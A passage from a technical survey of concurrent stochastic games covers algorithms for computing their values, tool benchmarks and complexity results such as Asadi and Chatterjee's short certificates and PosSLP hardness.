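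In 2008, de Alfaro and colleagues proposed improving both players' strategies until the bounds they give on the value meet. For the safety player, the local improvement rule can get stuck at a suboptimal strategy. Suppose that player can stay put, which is safe, or toss a fair coin that leads to permanent safety or to a loss. Choosing between these two moves uniformly at random guarantees a win with probability 1/2, because the player eventually tosses the coin. With an estimate of 1/2, staying put looks no better than tossing, so the rule leaves the strategy unchanged, although always staying put would win for certain.

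Chatterjee and colleagues therefore added a second kind of improvement step, which solves a turn-based game built from the whole concurrent game. The size of this turn-based game is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of actions. In the 2012 version of their paper, they acknowledged a "serious and irreparable error" in the earlier convergence theorem and gave a modified algorithm with a new proof. The title of the 2013 journal version limits strategy improvement for safety to turn-based games. Grobelna and colleagues describe their own stopping rule as the first sound one for value iteration on concurrent games. Each strategy's bound is correct on its own, so the dispute is only about whether the bounds always meet.

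### Computing values exactly

*Exact algorithms for solving stochastic games* (Hansen, Koucký, Lauritzen and colleagues, 2011) computes values by bisection. For a reachability game, we pick an undecided state $s$, guess that its value is $z$, and turn $s$ into a final state with payoff $z$. The remaining game has one fewer undecided state, so we can solve it recursively. We then put the resulting values into the matrix game at $s$. If the value of this matrix game is greater than $z$, the guess was too low. Otherwise the value of $s$ is at most $z$.

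In the shutter game, the matrix game has value 0.412 when $z = 0.40$ and 0.415 when $z = 0.42$, so the value of the shutter game lies between 0.40 and 0.42. The test is reliable because raising $z$ never raises the value of the matrix game by more than the same amount. Once that value is at most $z$, it cannot exceed $z$ for any larger $z$, so the test locates the least solution, which is the smallest $z$ that equals the value of the matrix game.

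Bisection approximates the value of a game, and a close enough approximation determines the value exactly. The values of games of a given size are roots of integer polynomials with bounded degrees and coefficients, and two different numbers of this kind cannot be arbitrarily close.

The algorithm takes polynomial time if the number of states is fixed. It becomes slow with many states because the recursive calls need more and more precision. A guess of 0.99 in Skirmish gives a matrix game whose value exceeds the guess by only about 0.0001. We therefore have to compute the matrix game with twice as many digits to detect an error of 0.01, and the number of digits can double again at each level of the recursion. Grobelna and colleagues note that even in the best case, the time is doubly exponential in the number of states.

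Oliu-Barton (2021), in *New algorithms for solving zero-sum stochastic games*, avoids the recursion with a formula that he and Attia had found for discounted games. Suppose each player fixes one action per state. Let $Q$ be the transition matrix of the resulting Markov chain, $\gamma$ the discounted payoff from the starting state, and $d=\det(I-\lambda Q)$, which is always positive. For a guess $z$, we form one large matrix game whose rows and columns are the players' deterministic memoryless strategies and whose entries are

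$$d\cdot(\gamma-z).$$

The value of this matrix game is positive if $z$ is below the discounted value, 0 if $z$ equals it, and negative if $z$ is above it. Bisection on $z$ therefore finds the discounted value.

The factor $d$ is needed because players may randomise afresh at every visit to a state, and the payoff from doing so is not the average of the payoffs $\gamma$ of the deterministic strategies. Each row of $I-\lambda Q$ depends only on the actions at one state, and a determinant is linear in each row, so averaging the entries $d\cdot(\gamma-z)$ gives the entry for the randomised strategy if the choices at different states are independent. When $z$ is the discounted value, player 1's optimal memoryless strategy makes this entry at least 0 against every column, and player 2's makes it at most 0 against every row.

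For $n$ states and $m$ actions, the matrix has $m^n$ rows and columns, so 20 states with two actions give about a million rows and a million columns. The matrix's size is exponential but not doubly exponential in the number of states, which Grobelna and colleagues cite as an advantage over all other known algorithms. For limit-average games, Oliu-Barton uses a discount factor very close to 1. Asadi and Chatterjee note that a factor doubly exponentially close to 1 is enough to approximate the limit-average value.

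### Parity games

The value of a parity game also solves the local equations, but it is generally neither the least nor the greatest solution. De Alfaro and Majumdar (2001), in *Quantitative solution of omega-regular games*, combine the two kinds of solution by nesting them, as the algorithms for limit-sure winning do, but with numbers instead of sets of states. Their formula has one estimate for each priority, with the highest priority outermost. It takes greatest fixpoints for even priorities and least fixpoints for odd ones. At a state with priority $i$, we build the matrix game from the estimate for $i$.

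In repeated Skirmish, player 1 has to get home infinitely often. The outer estimate is for the value of being back at *hide* after a visit to *home*, and it starts at 1. The inner computation then approximates the value of getting home once more. Its result tends to 1, so the outer estimate stays at 1, which is the correct value.

However, the inner computation takes infinitely many steps, and stopping it early can give the wrong value. If we stop it after 99 steps each time, the estimate at *hide* is 0.99 after the first pass, $0.99^2$ after the second, and about 0.37 after 100. It tends to 0, although the value is 1. De Alfaro and Majumdar avoid this problem by writing the nested fixpoints as a formula about real numbers. A decision procedure for the first-order theory of the reals can then compare the value with any threshold.

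*Concurrent Stochastic Games with Stateful-discounted and Parity Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee, Saona and Svoboda, 2024) uses discounting instead, with a discount factor that depends on the current state's priority. We can think of this as a game that has a small probability of ending in each round, and a much larger one at higher priorities. Player 1 wins if the game ends at a state with an even priority. If the probabilities differ enough, the game almost always ends at the highest priority that keeps recurring.

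"Enough" can be a lot when the players choose simultaneously. In repeated Skirmish, let the game end with probability $\beta$ at *home*, which has priority 2, and with probability $\alpha$ at *hide* and *wet*, which have priority 1. Solving the local equations gives a value at *home* of

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+(1-\beta)\sqrt\alpha}.$$

If $\beta=10^{-3}$ and $\alpha=10^{-6}$, this is about 1/2, even though a visit to *home* is a thousand times more likely to end the game than a visit to *hide*. With $\alpha=10^{-10}$, it is about 0.99. The probability $\alpha$ must be small compared with $\beta^2$ because player 1 needs many rounds at *hide* to get home safely. The value of the parity game is therefore a limit in which the probabilities tend to 0 one after another, starting with the lowest priority.

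This reduction gives an algorithm that approximates the values of parity games in polynomial time when the number of states is fixed. The exponent of its running time grows only logarithmically with the number of actions, rather than linearly as in earlier algorithms.

*Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) gives the first value iteration with both lower and upper bounds for turn-based parity games with chance. Local updates alone cannot make these bounds converge, so the algorithm repeatedly computes the almost-sure winning states of smaller games that depend on the current bounds, and uses these states to correct the bounds. The method relies on deterministic, memoryless optimal strategies, which concurrent games may not have.

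### What current tools can handle

PRISM-games is a model checker, a program that automatically checks whether a model meets a specification. It supports concurrent games with chance and uses value iteration. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), it builds the whole game, stores it as sparse matrices, and solves the matrix games with a linear programming library.

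He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, report the following times on a laptop-class processor with 16 GB of memory. In each game, one side tries to minimise an expected cost, such as the time until it reaches its goal:

| Game | States | Average actions per side | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots crossing a grid | 20,450 | 2.7 and 2.7 | 39 | 16 seconds |
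| User-centric network | 32,214 | 2.1 and 1.9 | 60 | 13 minutes |
| Aloha, a protocol for sharing a radio channel | 2,237,981 | just over 1 each | 343 | 78 minutes |

The number of actions affects running time more than the number of states does. In the Aloha game, hardly any state offers a real choice, so almost all the matrix games are trivial. The network game has states with 16 actions for one side and 8 for the other. It has only about one and a half times as many states as the robot game but takes almost 50 times as long. A larger version of the network game, with 714,849 states, took about eleven hours.

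The step counts for these games combine two runs of value iteration. Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and colleagues had already used two runs for expected rewards in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020). In He and Parker's version, the first run uses slightly altered rewards to find an upper estimate, and the second starts from that estimate and uses the real rewards.

He and Parker also extend the tool to games whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within given intervals. They assume the worst case, in which nature sides with player 2 and picks the probabilities after both players have chosen their actions. Nature only has to pick among the corners of the permitted range, so the result is again a finite concurrent game. The program does not construct this game, but in each step finds the worst probabilities for every pair of actions and then solves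 the usual matrix games. In their zero-sum benchmarks, this took at most about twice as long as solving the ordinary game, and in the largest Aloha game it was slightly faster because the estimates converged in fewer steps.

For objectives with a time limit of $k$ rounds, $k$ steps of value iteration give the exact value, apart from rounding. Without a time limit, PRISM-games stops when the estimates settle, so its answers have no guaranteed error bound. Grobelna and colleagues leave an efficient implementation of their stopping rule in PRISM-games to future work.

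## How hard is it to decide whether the value reaches a threshold?

Lower and upper bounds on a value settle whether it is at least 1/2 once both bounds lie on the same side of 1/2. If the value is exactly 1/2, that may never happen, however long value iteration runs. Asadi and Chatterjee therefore distinguish three problems about a state $s$ of a game with rational probabilities:

- The exact problem: given a rational threshold $\alpha$, decide whether $\mathrm{val}(s)\ge\alpha$.
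- The approximation problem: given a tolerance $\varepsilon=2^{-k}$, compute a number within $\varepsilon$ of the value of every state.
- The gap problem: given $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, decide whether $\mathrm{val}(s)\ge\alpha+\varepsilon$ or $\mathrm{val}(s)\le\alpha-\varepsilon$. If the value lies strictly between these two numbers, either answer counts as correct.

The shutter game has value $\sqrt2-1=0.41421\ldots$, so for $\alpha=0.4142$ the answer to the exact problem is yes. An approximation within 0.001 cannot show this, and in the gap problem with $\varepsilon=0.001$ either answer is correct. An algorithm for the approximation problem also solves the gap problem, because it can approximate the value within $\varepsilon/2$ and compare the result with $\alpha$. The exact problem is harder because a value can be very close to a threshold without reaching it.

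### A sentence about real numbers

The exact problem is decidable because we can write it as a sentence about real numbers. For reachability, the value is the least solution of the local equations, and the same argument shows that a solution of certain inequalities is already an upper bound on the value. Suppose we have a number $x(t)$ between 0 and 1 for every state $t$, with $x=1$ on the target, and a distribution $\tau_s$ over player 2's actions at every other state $s$. If

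$$\sum_b \tau_s(b)\sum_t\delta(s,a,b)(t)\,x(t)\ \le\ x(s)$$

for every such state $s$ and every action $a$ of player 1, then player 2 can use $\tau$ to keep the probability of reaching the target at or below $x(s)$. So the value at $s$ is below $\alpha$ exactly when there are real numbers $x$ and $\tau$ that satisfy these inequalities and $x(s)<\alpha$.

In the shutter game, let player 2 stand left with probability $y$. The sentence then states that there are numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 with

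$$y\le x,\qquad (1-y)\,\frac{1+x}{2}\le x,\qquad x<\alpha.$$

For $\alpha=0.42$ the sentence is true, since $x=y=5/12$ works. For $\alpha=0.41$ it is false, because the first two inequalities imply $x^2+2x-1\ge0$ and therefore $x\ge\sqrt2-1$.

The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding sentences of this kind, which assert that some real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients. The class $\exists\mathbb R$ contains every problem that reduces to it in polynomial time. *Beyond Bits* (2026) describes $\exists\mathbb R$ as the analogue of NP in which the certificate consists of real numbers and the checker can calculate with them exactly. Ordinary certificates are not enough because the numbers may be irrational or have too many digits to write down. The universal theory of the reals is the corresponding problem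 for sentences asserting that all real numbers satisfy such a combination, and its class is co-$\exists\mathbb R$. Both classes lie inside PSPACE, $\exists\mathbb R$ contains NP, and co-$\exists\mathbb R$ contains coNP.

Etessami and Yannakakis used a sentence like the one above to show that the exact problem for reachability is in co-$\exists\mathbb R$. Proving that a value is at least $\alpha$ this way is harder, because if we reverse the inequalities and let player 1 choose the distributions, a solution can be larger than the value. In the game where player 1 can wait or toss a coin, $x=0.9$ satisfies the reversed inequality because waiting leaves $x$ unchanged, but the value is 1/2. In 2008, Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger wrote the exact problem for limit-average games as a sentence that alternates a constant number of times between "there are" and "for all", which puts it in PSPACE.

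### Sums of square roots

Etessami and Yannakakis showed in 2008 that if the exact problem has ordinary short certificates, and so is in NP, then the square-root-sum problem is in NP too. Whether it is remains a long-standing open question in computational geometry. The square-root-sum problem is to decide, given positive integers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and an integer $k$, whether $\sqrt{a_1}+\dots+\sqrt{a_n}\ge k$. The obvious method is to compute the roots to enough decimal places, but nobody has proved that a polynomial number of places is enough. Such sums can be very close to each other. For example, $\sqrt5+\sqrt6+\sqrt{18}$ and $\sqrt4+\sqrt{12}+\sqrt{12}$ differ by less than 0.000005.

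We can turn the problem into a game with Oliu-Barton's absorbing games, which have value $\sqrt a$ for any positive integer $a$. Let $A$ be the largest of the integers $a_i$. Dividing all payoffs by $A$ gives games with values $\sqrt{a_i}/A$ and payoffs between 0 and 1, which we can replace by probabilities of reaching a target. A starting state that leads to each of the $n$ games with probability $1/n$ then has value

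$$\frac{\sqrt{a_1}+\dots+\sqrt{a_n}}{nA}.$$

Comparing this value with $k/(nA)$ answers the original question. The exact problem is therefore at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem.

*Beyond Optimality* distinguishes asking whether the value is at least $\alpha$ from asking whether some strategy guarantees at least $\alpha$. In Skirmish, for example, the value is 1, but no strategy guarantees 1. Player 1's value exceeds $\alpha$ exactly when player 2's is below $1-\alpha$, so deciding whether the value exceeds $\alpha$ amounts to the exact problem with the players swapped. Deciding whether some strategy achieves more than $\alpha$ against every opponent is a separate problem, because of hyperoptimal strategies. Asadi, Brice and Henzinger solve this last problem in polynomial time for absorbing games. For safety games, they show that it is in $\exists\mathbb R$ and at least as hard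 as the square-root-sum problem.

### The claims of 2004 and 2006

Square-root sums are not an obstacle to approximating the value. In 2004, Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński claimed that for every fixed $\varepsilon$, the gap problem for reachability is in NP and coNP. Etessami and Yannakakis pointed out an error in the proof, and strategies written out in full were later ruled out as certificates because they can require doubly exponential patience. Asadi and Chatterjee proved the claim by a different method in November 2026, even when $\varepsilon$ is part of the input.

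In *The Complexity of Quantitative Concurrent Parity Games* (2006), Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger claimed that the values of parity games can be decided in both NP and coNP. Reachability is a special case, so writing out strategies cannot prove this either. The claim remains unproved for exact thresholds, where it would also put the square-root-sum problem in NP. In 2024, Chatterjee and three colleagues presented a bound for approximating parity values as an improvement, although it is weaker than the 2006 claim. The 2006 theorem about memoryless $\varepsilon$-optimal strategies in co-Büchi games still stands, and the bound of NP and coNP now holds for the gap problem.

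In 2013, Frederiksen and Miltersen made the first substantial progress on approximation after these errors. They stored probabilities as floating-point numbers $m\cdot2^x$ with the exponent $x$ in binary, so a near-optimal strategy for a reachability game has a short description even when its probabilities are tiny. They still needed a way to check the strategy. Fixing it leaves the opponent with a Markov decision process. Linear programming can normally solve such a process in polynomial time, but here the probabilities would have exponentially many digits if written out. Frederiksen and Miltersen allowed the checking algorithm to use an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that answers any question in NP in one step.

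Frederiksen and Miltersen showed that approximating the value is in TFNP with an NP oracle. TFNP is the class of search problems in which every input has a solution of polynomial length and a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution. Finding the prime factors of an integer is an example, because every integer above 1 has a prime factorization, which can be checked by multiplying the factors and testing whether each is prime. In 2024, Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke extended Frederiksen and Miltersen's result to limit-average games, and Chatterjee and colleagues extended it to parity games.

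### Certificates that need only one step

Asadi and Chatterjee removed the oracle by adding bounds on the values to the certificate. They first replaced the limit-average game with a discounted one with discount factor $\lambda=1-2^{-2^B}$. Oliu-Barton proved that a $B$ of polynomial size brings the discounted values as close to the limit-average values as required. Reachability is a special case of limit average, so the method also applies to it.

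The certificate, which they call a witness, consists of

- a memoryless strategy for each player, and
- for each strategy, a lower and an upper bound at every state on what the discounted game is worth once that strategy is fixed.

Write $\sigma$ for player 1's strategy and $L$ for its lower bounds. The checker confirms that, for every state $s$ and every action $b$ of player 2,

$$L(s)\ \le\ \sum_a\sigma(s)(a)\Big((1-\lambda)\,r(s,a,b)+\lambda\sum_t\delta(s,a,b)(t)\,L(t)\Big),$$

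where $r(s,a,b)$ is the reward. The right-hand side is what player 1 gets on average if the game runs for one round and then pays out the bound at the next state. If it is never less than $L(s)$, running the game for two rounds, three rounds and so on does not make it less either. Because of the discounting, the eventual payout counts for less and less, so in the limit $\sigma$ guarantees $L(s)$. The coin game shows why the discounting is needed. With $\lambda<1$, waiting no longer preserves a bound of 0.9, since it would require $0.9\le0.9\lambda$.

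The upper bounds satisfy the corresponding reverse inequalities. For each strategy, the lower and upper bounds must be at most $\varepsilon/2$ apart, and the two strategies' intervals must overlap at every state. The value then lies between player 1's lower bound and player 2's upper bound, which are at most $\varepsilon$ apart.

In Skirmish with target *home*, take $\lambda=1-2^{-16}$ and let player 1 run with probability $p=1/256$. We can use the lower bounds $L=127/128\approx0.99219$ at *hide*, 1 at *home* and 0 at *wet*. If player 2 waits, the right-hand side is $\lambda((1-p)L+p)\approx0.99220$, and if player 2 throws, it is $\lambda(1-p)\approx0.99608$. Both are at least $L$, so the check succeeds. The witness can have player 2 throw in every round, and the interval from $127/128$ to 1 works at *hide* for both strategies. The witness therefore proves that the discounted value is at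 least $127/128$. Checking it takes only one comparison per action, with no need to analyze how the whole game unfolds.

### Sums of signed powers of two

The check against waiting succeeds by a margin of only 0.000015, so rounding could make it fail. In larger games the margins can be doubly exponentially small. Short floating-point numbers are not enough for exact arithmetic with such margins, because $\frac12$ and $2^{-2^n}$ both have short floating-point representations but their difference has $2^n-1$ significant binary digits.

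Asadi and Chatterjee instead write each number as a sum of signed powers of two,

$$\pm2^{-a_1}\pm2^{-a_2}\pm\dots\pm2^{-a_\ell},$$

and store the exponents in binary. The difference above then has just two terms. The exponent of $2^{-2^{39}}$, the tiny probability from Purgatory with 40 states, takes only 40 bits.

To add two such numbers, we combine their lists of terms. To multiply them, we multiply every term of one by every term of the other, adding the exponents. To compare them, we subtract one from the other and simplify. Two terms with equal exponents cancel if their signs differ and otherwise merge into a single term of twice the size. Once all exponents differ, the term with the largest exponent is larger in absolute value than the sum of the others, so its sign is the sign of the difference. These operations take polynomial time as long as the number of successive multiplications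 is bounded, and the one-step check multiplies only a few numbers at a time. The encoding cannot express 1/3, but the checker can clear the denominators of the game's probabilities and rewards before comparing.

### Why short bounds exist

For certificates to be useful, a short one must always exist. To obtain strategies with short descriptions, Asadi and Chatterjee start from optimal strategies of the discounted game. They drop all probabilities below a tiny threshold and keep only the leading binary digits of the others. This rounding changes each remaining probability only by a factor close to 1, even if the probability is very small, and a theorem of Solan then bounds the change in the game's outcome.

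The bounds are more difficult, because truncating each value separately fails when two values nearly coincide. Suppose a state $s$ has reward 0 and leads to a state $t$ that has reward 1/3 at every step forever. Their values are $\lambda/3$ and $1/3$, which differ only after exponentially many digits, so both get the same bound. But the check requires $L(s)\le\lambda L(t)$, which is false if the two bounds are equal and positive.

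We can instead cut off the digits of the gaps between successive values. A gap has its own leading digits even when it is tiny. However, this can fail too, as in an example with three states. The state *top* pays 1 forever and *bottom* pays 1/6 forever. From *middle*, which pays 2/3 once, the play moves to *top* with probability 3/5 and to *bottom* with probability 2/5. The values are 1, 1/6 and 2/3. Since $\lambda$ is almost 1, the bound at *middle* must essentially be no greater than the average of the bounds at the next state:

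| | Value | Gaps cut off separately | Gaps cut off with rising slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *top* | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.875 |
| *middle* | 2/3 | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| *bottom* | 1/6 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Average after *middle* | 2/3 | 0.6125 | 0.575 |
| Check at *middle* | | fails | succeeds |

In the third column, the upper gap has shrunk from 1/3 to 5/16 but the lower gap is still 1/2, so *middle* is too high relative to its successors. In the last column, the gaps from 0 upwards are 1/8, 7/16 and 5/16, which are 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% of the true gaps of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

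The percentages increase, so the bound is a convex function $f$ of the value. A convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, which is exactly what the check needs:

$$f(\mathrm{val}(s))\ \le\ (1-\lambda)f(r)+\lambda\sum_t\delta(t)f(\mathrm{val}(t)).$$

This is the case where $s$ has one action, with reward $r$ and transition probabilities $\delta(t)$. Since $f(x)\le x$, replacing $f(r)$ with $r$ cannot make the right-hand side smaller. The same argument works when a player can choose among several actions.

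Asadi and Chatterjee multiply the gaps by factors slightly below 1 that increase from left to right, and then truncate the products. The factors increase enough to outweigh the truncation error, so the function is always convex. Keeping enough digits makes every slope at least $1-\varepsilon/2$, so the bounds are within $\varepsilon/2$ of the values. In a game with $n$ states, each bound is a sum of at most $n+1$ truncated gaps, so its length is polynomial. Swapping the players and replacing each reward $r$ by $1-r$ gives the upper bounds.

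These certificates put approximation in TFNP and the gap problem in both NP and coNP. For the gap problem, a certificate proves a "yes" if its lower bound is at least $\alpha$ and a "no" if its upper bound is at most $\alpha$. The results also cover parity games, through the reduction to a discounted game with a separate discount factor for each priority.

| Problem | Before November 2026 | Asadi and Chatterjee |
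|---|---|---|
| Approximation | TFNP with an NP oracle | TFNP |
| Gap | NP and coNP, each with an NP oracle | NP and coNP |
| Exact, reachability | co-$\exists\mathbb R$ | $\exists\mathbb R$ and co-$\exists\mathbb R$ |
| Exact, limit-average | PSPACE | $\exists\mathbb R$ and co-$\exists\mathbb R$ |

The first two rows apply to reachability, limit-average and parity objectives. If the gap problem were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. But membership in TFNP does not give a fast way to find a witness, and it is still open whether approximation can be done in polynomial time.

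### Exact thresholds in both theories of the reals

Discounting also solves the problem that blocked an existential sentence for "the value is at least $\alpha$". The limit-average value is a root of an integer polynomial of bounded degree with bounded coefficients. If it differs from $\alpha$ at all, it therefore differs by at least some number $\eta=2^{-2^k}$, where $k$ is polynomial in the size of the game. Asadi and Chatterjee choose $\lambda$ so close to 1 that the discounted value $\mathrm{val}_\lambda(s)$ is within $\eta/4$ of the limit-average value, and move the threshold down by $\eta/2$. Then

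$$\mathrm{val}(s)\ge\alpha\iff\mathrm{val}_\lambda(s)>\alpha-\tfrac{\eta}{2},\qquad \mathrm{val}(s)<\alpha\iff\mathrm{val}_\lambda(s)<\alpha-\tfrac{\eta}{2}.$$

A strategy of player 1 with lower bounds proves the first inequality, and a strategy of player 2 with upper bounds proves the second. Both can be written as existential sentences over the reals, since the probabilities and bounds can be arbitrary real numbers. The sentences must also include $\eta$ and $\lambda$, which can be written briefly using repeated squaring, since $x_0=\frac12$ and $x_{i+1}=x_i^2$ give $x_i=2^{-2^i}$. So "yes" and "no" answers both have certificates made of real numbers, and the exact problem is in both $\exists\mathbb R$ and co-$\exists\mathbb R$.

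### Multiplication with a two-by-two game

Asadi and Chatterjee also strengthened the lower bound. A straight-line program is a list of integers that starts with 0 and 1, where each further entry is the sum, difference or product of two earlier ones. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether the last integer is positive. A short program can produce a huge number. For example, computing $1+1=2$ and then squaring 30 times gives $2^{2^{30}}$, which has over a billion binary digits. The square-root-sum problem reduces to PosSLP in polynomial time if we may ask several PosSLP questions.

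To simulate such a program with a reachability game, we need states whose values are the sums, differences and products of other states' values. We use the centred value $2\,\mathrm{val}(s)-1$, which is 1 at the target, $-1$ at a permanent loss and 0 at states of value $1/2$. Swapping the players' roles changes the sign of a centred value, and a fair coin toss between two states averages their centred values.

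Multiplication requires both players to randomise. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ have centred values $x$ and $y$, and let $\bar s_1$ and $\bar s_2$ be the states with the players' roles swapped. In the new state, each pair of actions decides the game immediately with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to one of two states, with probability 1/4 each:

| | Player 2 picks $b_1$ | Player 2 picks $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
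| Player 1 picks $a_1$ | win, or $s_1$ or $\bar s_2$ | loss, or $s_1$ or $s_2$ |
| Player 1 picks $a_2$ | loss, or $\bar s_1$ or $\bar s_2$ | win, or $\bar s_1$ or $s_2$ |

Since $s_1$ has value $(1+x)/2$ and $\bar s_1$ has value $(1-x)/2$, and likewise for $s_2$ and $y$, the matrix game is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\frac34+\frac{x-y}8&\frac14+\frac{x+y}8\\[4pt]\frac14-\frac{x+y}8&\frac34-\frac{x-y}8\end{pmatrix}.$$

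This is MatchBit's table with small adjustments. Let player 1 pick $a_1$ with probability $\frac12+\frac y4$. Against $b_1$, the expected payoff is the average of the first column plus $\frac y4$ times the difference between its entries:

$$\Big(\frac12-\frac y8\Big)+\frac y4\Big(\frac12+\frac x4\Big)=\frac12+\frac{xy}{16}.$$

Against $b_2$, it is

$$\Big(\frac12+\frac y8\Big)+\frac y4\Big(-\frac12+\frac x4\Big)=\frac12+\frac{xy}{16}.$$

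Player 2 can hold player 1 to the same number by picking $b_1$ with probability $\frac12-\frac x4$, so the value is $\frac12+\frac{xy}{16}$ and the centred value is $xy/8$. For $x=y=\frac12$, player 1 picks $a_1$ with probability 5/8 and wins with probability 33/64.

Centred values cannot exceed 1, so Asadi and Chatterjee represent each integer as a ratio of two centred values. Each line of the program gets a numerator state and a denominator state for its integer. They multiply and add these fractions by the usual rules. For $1+1$, the numerator has centred value 1/8 and the denominator 1/16, so the ratio is 2.

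The denominator is always positive, so the numerator state has value above 1/2 if the integer is positive and below 1/2 if it is negative. To avoid an integer of 0, the construction replaces the final result $z$ by $2z-1$. The exact problem is therefore PosSLP-hard, even if the threshold is 1/2, each player has two actions, every play ends and all transitions are deterministic. (Simultaneous choices can replace the coin tosses.)

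This is consistent with the short certificates for approximation, because the values may be doubly exponentially close to 1/2. For example, if a program starts with 1 and squares it nine times, the resulting integer is still 1, but the value of its numerator state exceeds 1/2 by only $2^{-1534}$.

### The counting hierarchy

New work on $\exists\mathbb R$ may further lower the upper bound for the exact problem. This work uses the counting hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes inside PSPACE. The first level, PP, contains the problems whose answer is the majority result of exponentially many polynomial-time computations. Each later level is defined the same way, except that the computations can also use an oracle for the level below.

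In February 2026, Andrews, Garg and Schost (2026), in *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy*, placed the problem of deciding whether polynomial equations have a complex solution in the counting hierarchy. In June, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still listed as open whether the corresponding problem for real numbers is in the hierarchy. Two similar proofs that it is followed in the autumn. Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, presents one that ChatGPT wrote in conversations ending on 29 September, which puts $\exists\mathbb R$ in the fourth level. OpenAI's proof, dated 4 October, puts it in the 26th. Meiburg writes that the most essential arguments of the ChatGPT proof appear correct, but nobody had verified either proof when Asadi and Chatterjee cited them in November.

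If the first proof is correct, the exact problem for reachability and limit-average games is also in the fourth level. The manuscript that Meiburg posted also contains a proof that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for PP can solve PosSLP. The hardness result and the upper bound would then be only a few levels of majority votes apart.

### Is polynomial time possible when players take turns?

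Even without simultaneous moves, nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for solving parity games, mean-payoff games or simple stochastic games. All three are turn-based. Parity games and mean-payoff games, which have a limit-average objective, have no chance moves. Simple stochastic games are reachability games with chance moves. Parity games reduce in polynomial time to mean-payoff games, which reduce in polynomial time to simple stochastic games. A polynomial-time algorithm for approximating the values of concurrent reachability games would solve all three.

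In November 2025, a preprint by van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, announced an algorithm that solves parity games with $n$ states and $m$ edges in time $O(n^2(n+m))$. The algorithm gives a wrong answer on the following game, in which the lowest priority that recurs forever decides the winner and player 1 wants it to be even:

| State | Priority | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | $b$ or $c$, as player 1 chooses |
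| $b$ | 2 | $a$ |
| $c$ | 0 | $d$ |
| $d$ | 1 | $e$ |
| $e$ | 3 | $d$ |

Player 1 loses from every state. If the play alternates between $a$ and $b$, the lowest recurring priority is 1, and if it moves to $c$, it continues to $d$ and $e$, where the lowest recurring priority is also 1. The algorithm starts with $b$ and $c$, the states with even priorities. It also accepts $a$, which has an odd priority, because player 1 can move from $a$ to $c$, which has a lower even priority. In the next step it discards $c$, because the play is certain to reach $d$ from there. But it keeps $a$, because it checks the reason for accepting $a$ only once, on the original game. It therefore ends with the set $\{a, b\}$ and declares that player 1 wins from both states. This contradicts the preprint's theorem that player 1 can win from every state in such a set, so the preprint does not show that parity games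 are in P.

Linear programming offered another route. *Combinatorial simplex algorithms can solve mean payoff games* (2014) showed that a certain kind of simplex algorithm would solve mean-payoff games in polynomial time if it were strongly polynomial, meaning that its number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. A simplex algorithm moves from corner to corner of a polyhedron along its edges. In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts describes this and another result as solutions to the two big open problems in optimisation. However, the 2014 theorem does not apply to linear programming algorithms other than simplex algorithms.

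The other result makes a suitable simplex algorithm less likely. According to *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026), in some polyhedra every path between certain corners has more than polynomially many edges. A simplex algorithm that starts at the wrong corner of such a polyhedron must therefore take more than polynomially many steps. However, the polyhedra that come from games could still have short paths.

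Parity and mean-payoff games can also be translated directly into linear programs, but the coefficients are exponentially long. The new algorithm would solve these programs in polynomially many arithmetic steps, though a single step could take exponential time. We could avoid writing the numbers out by storing them as straight-line programs, but comparing two of them would then be a PosSLP problem.

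Semidefinite programming extends linear programming with conditions on matrices. *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, 2024) reduces all three kinds of games to deciding whether a semidefinite program has a solution. The reduction takes polynomial time and avoids exponentially long numbers, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for the resulting problem.

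Parity games have had quasi-polynomial algorithms since 2017, and the harder mean-payoff and stochastic games now have them too. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an internal OpenAI model as of 7 October, includes quasi-polynomial algorithms for all three. Whether these games can be solved in polynomial time was still an open question in December 2026. In October, *Lasso Games* (2026) described parity games as being in NP and coNP, and in November, Asadi and Chatterjee described finding a polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games as an open problem.

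## Can the winner still be computed when players see only part of the play?

In a game with signals, each player receives a private signal after every round instead of seeing the state. The signal may reveal the new state, partly reveal it, or give no information. If the players choose $a$ and $b$ in state $s$, then $\delta(s,a,b)(t,c,d)$ is the probability that the game moves to $t$, player 1 receives signal $c$ and player 2 receives signal $d$. A strategy maps a player's own past signals to a distribution over actions. Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2008), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, include each player's latest action in the signal, so players remember what they did. If both signals always reveal the new state, the game is an ordinary concurrent game.

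Other papers use turn-based games in which a player cannot tell certain states apart. These games can still express simultaneous choice. In MatchBit, for example, player 2 can pick a bit first, as long as player 1 does not see it.

### A single blind player

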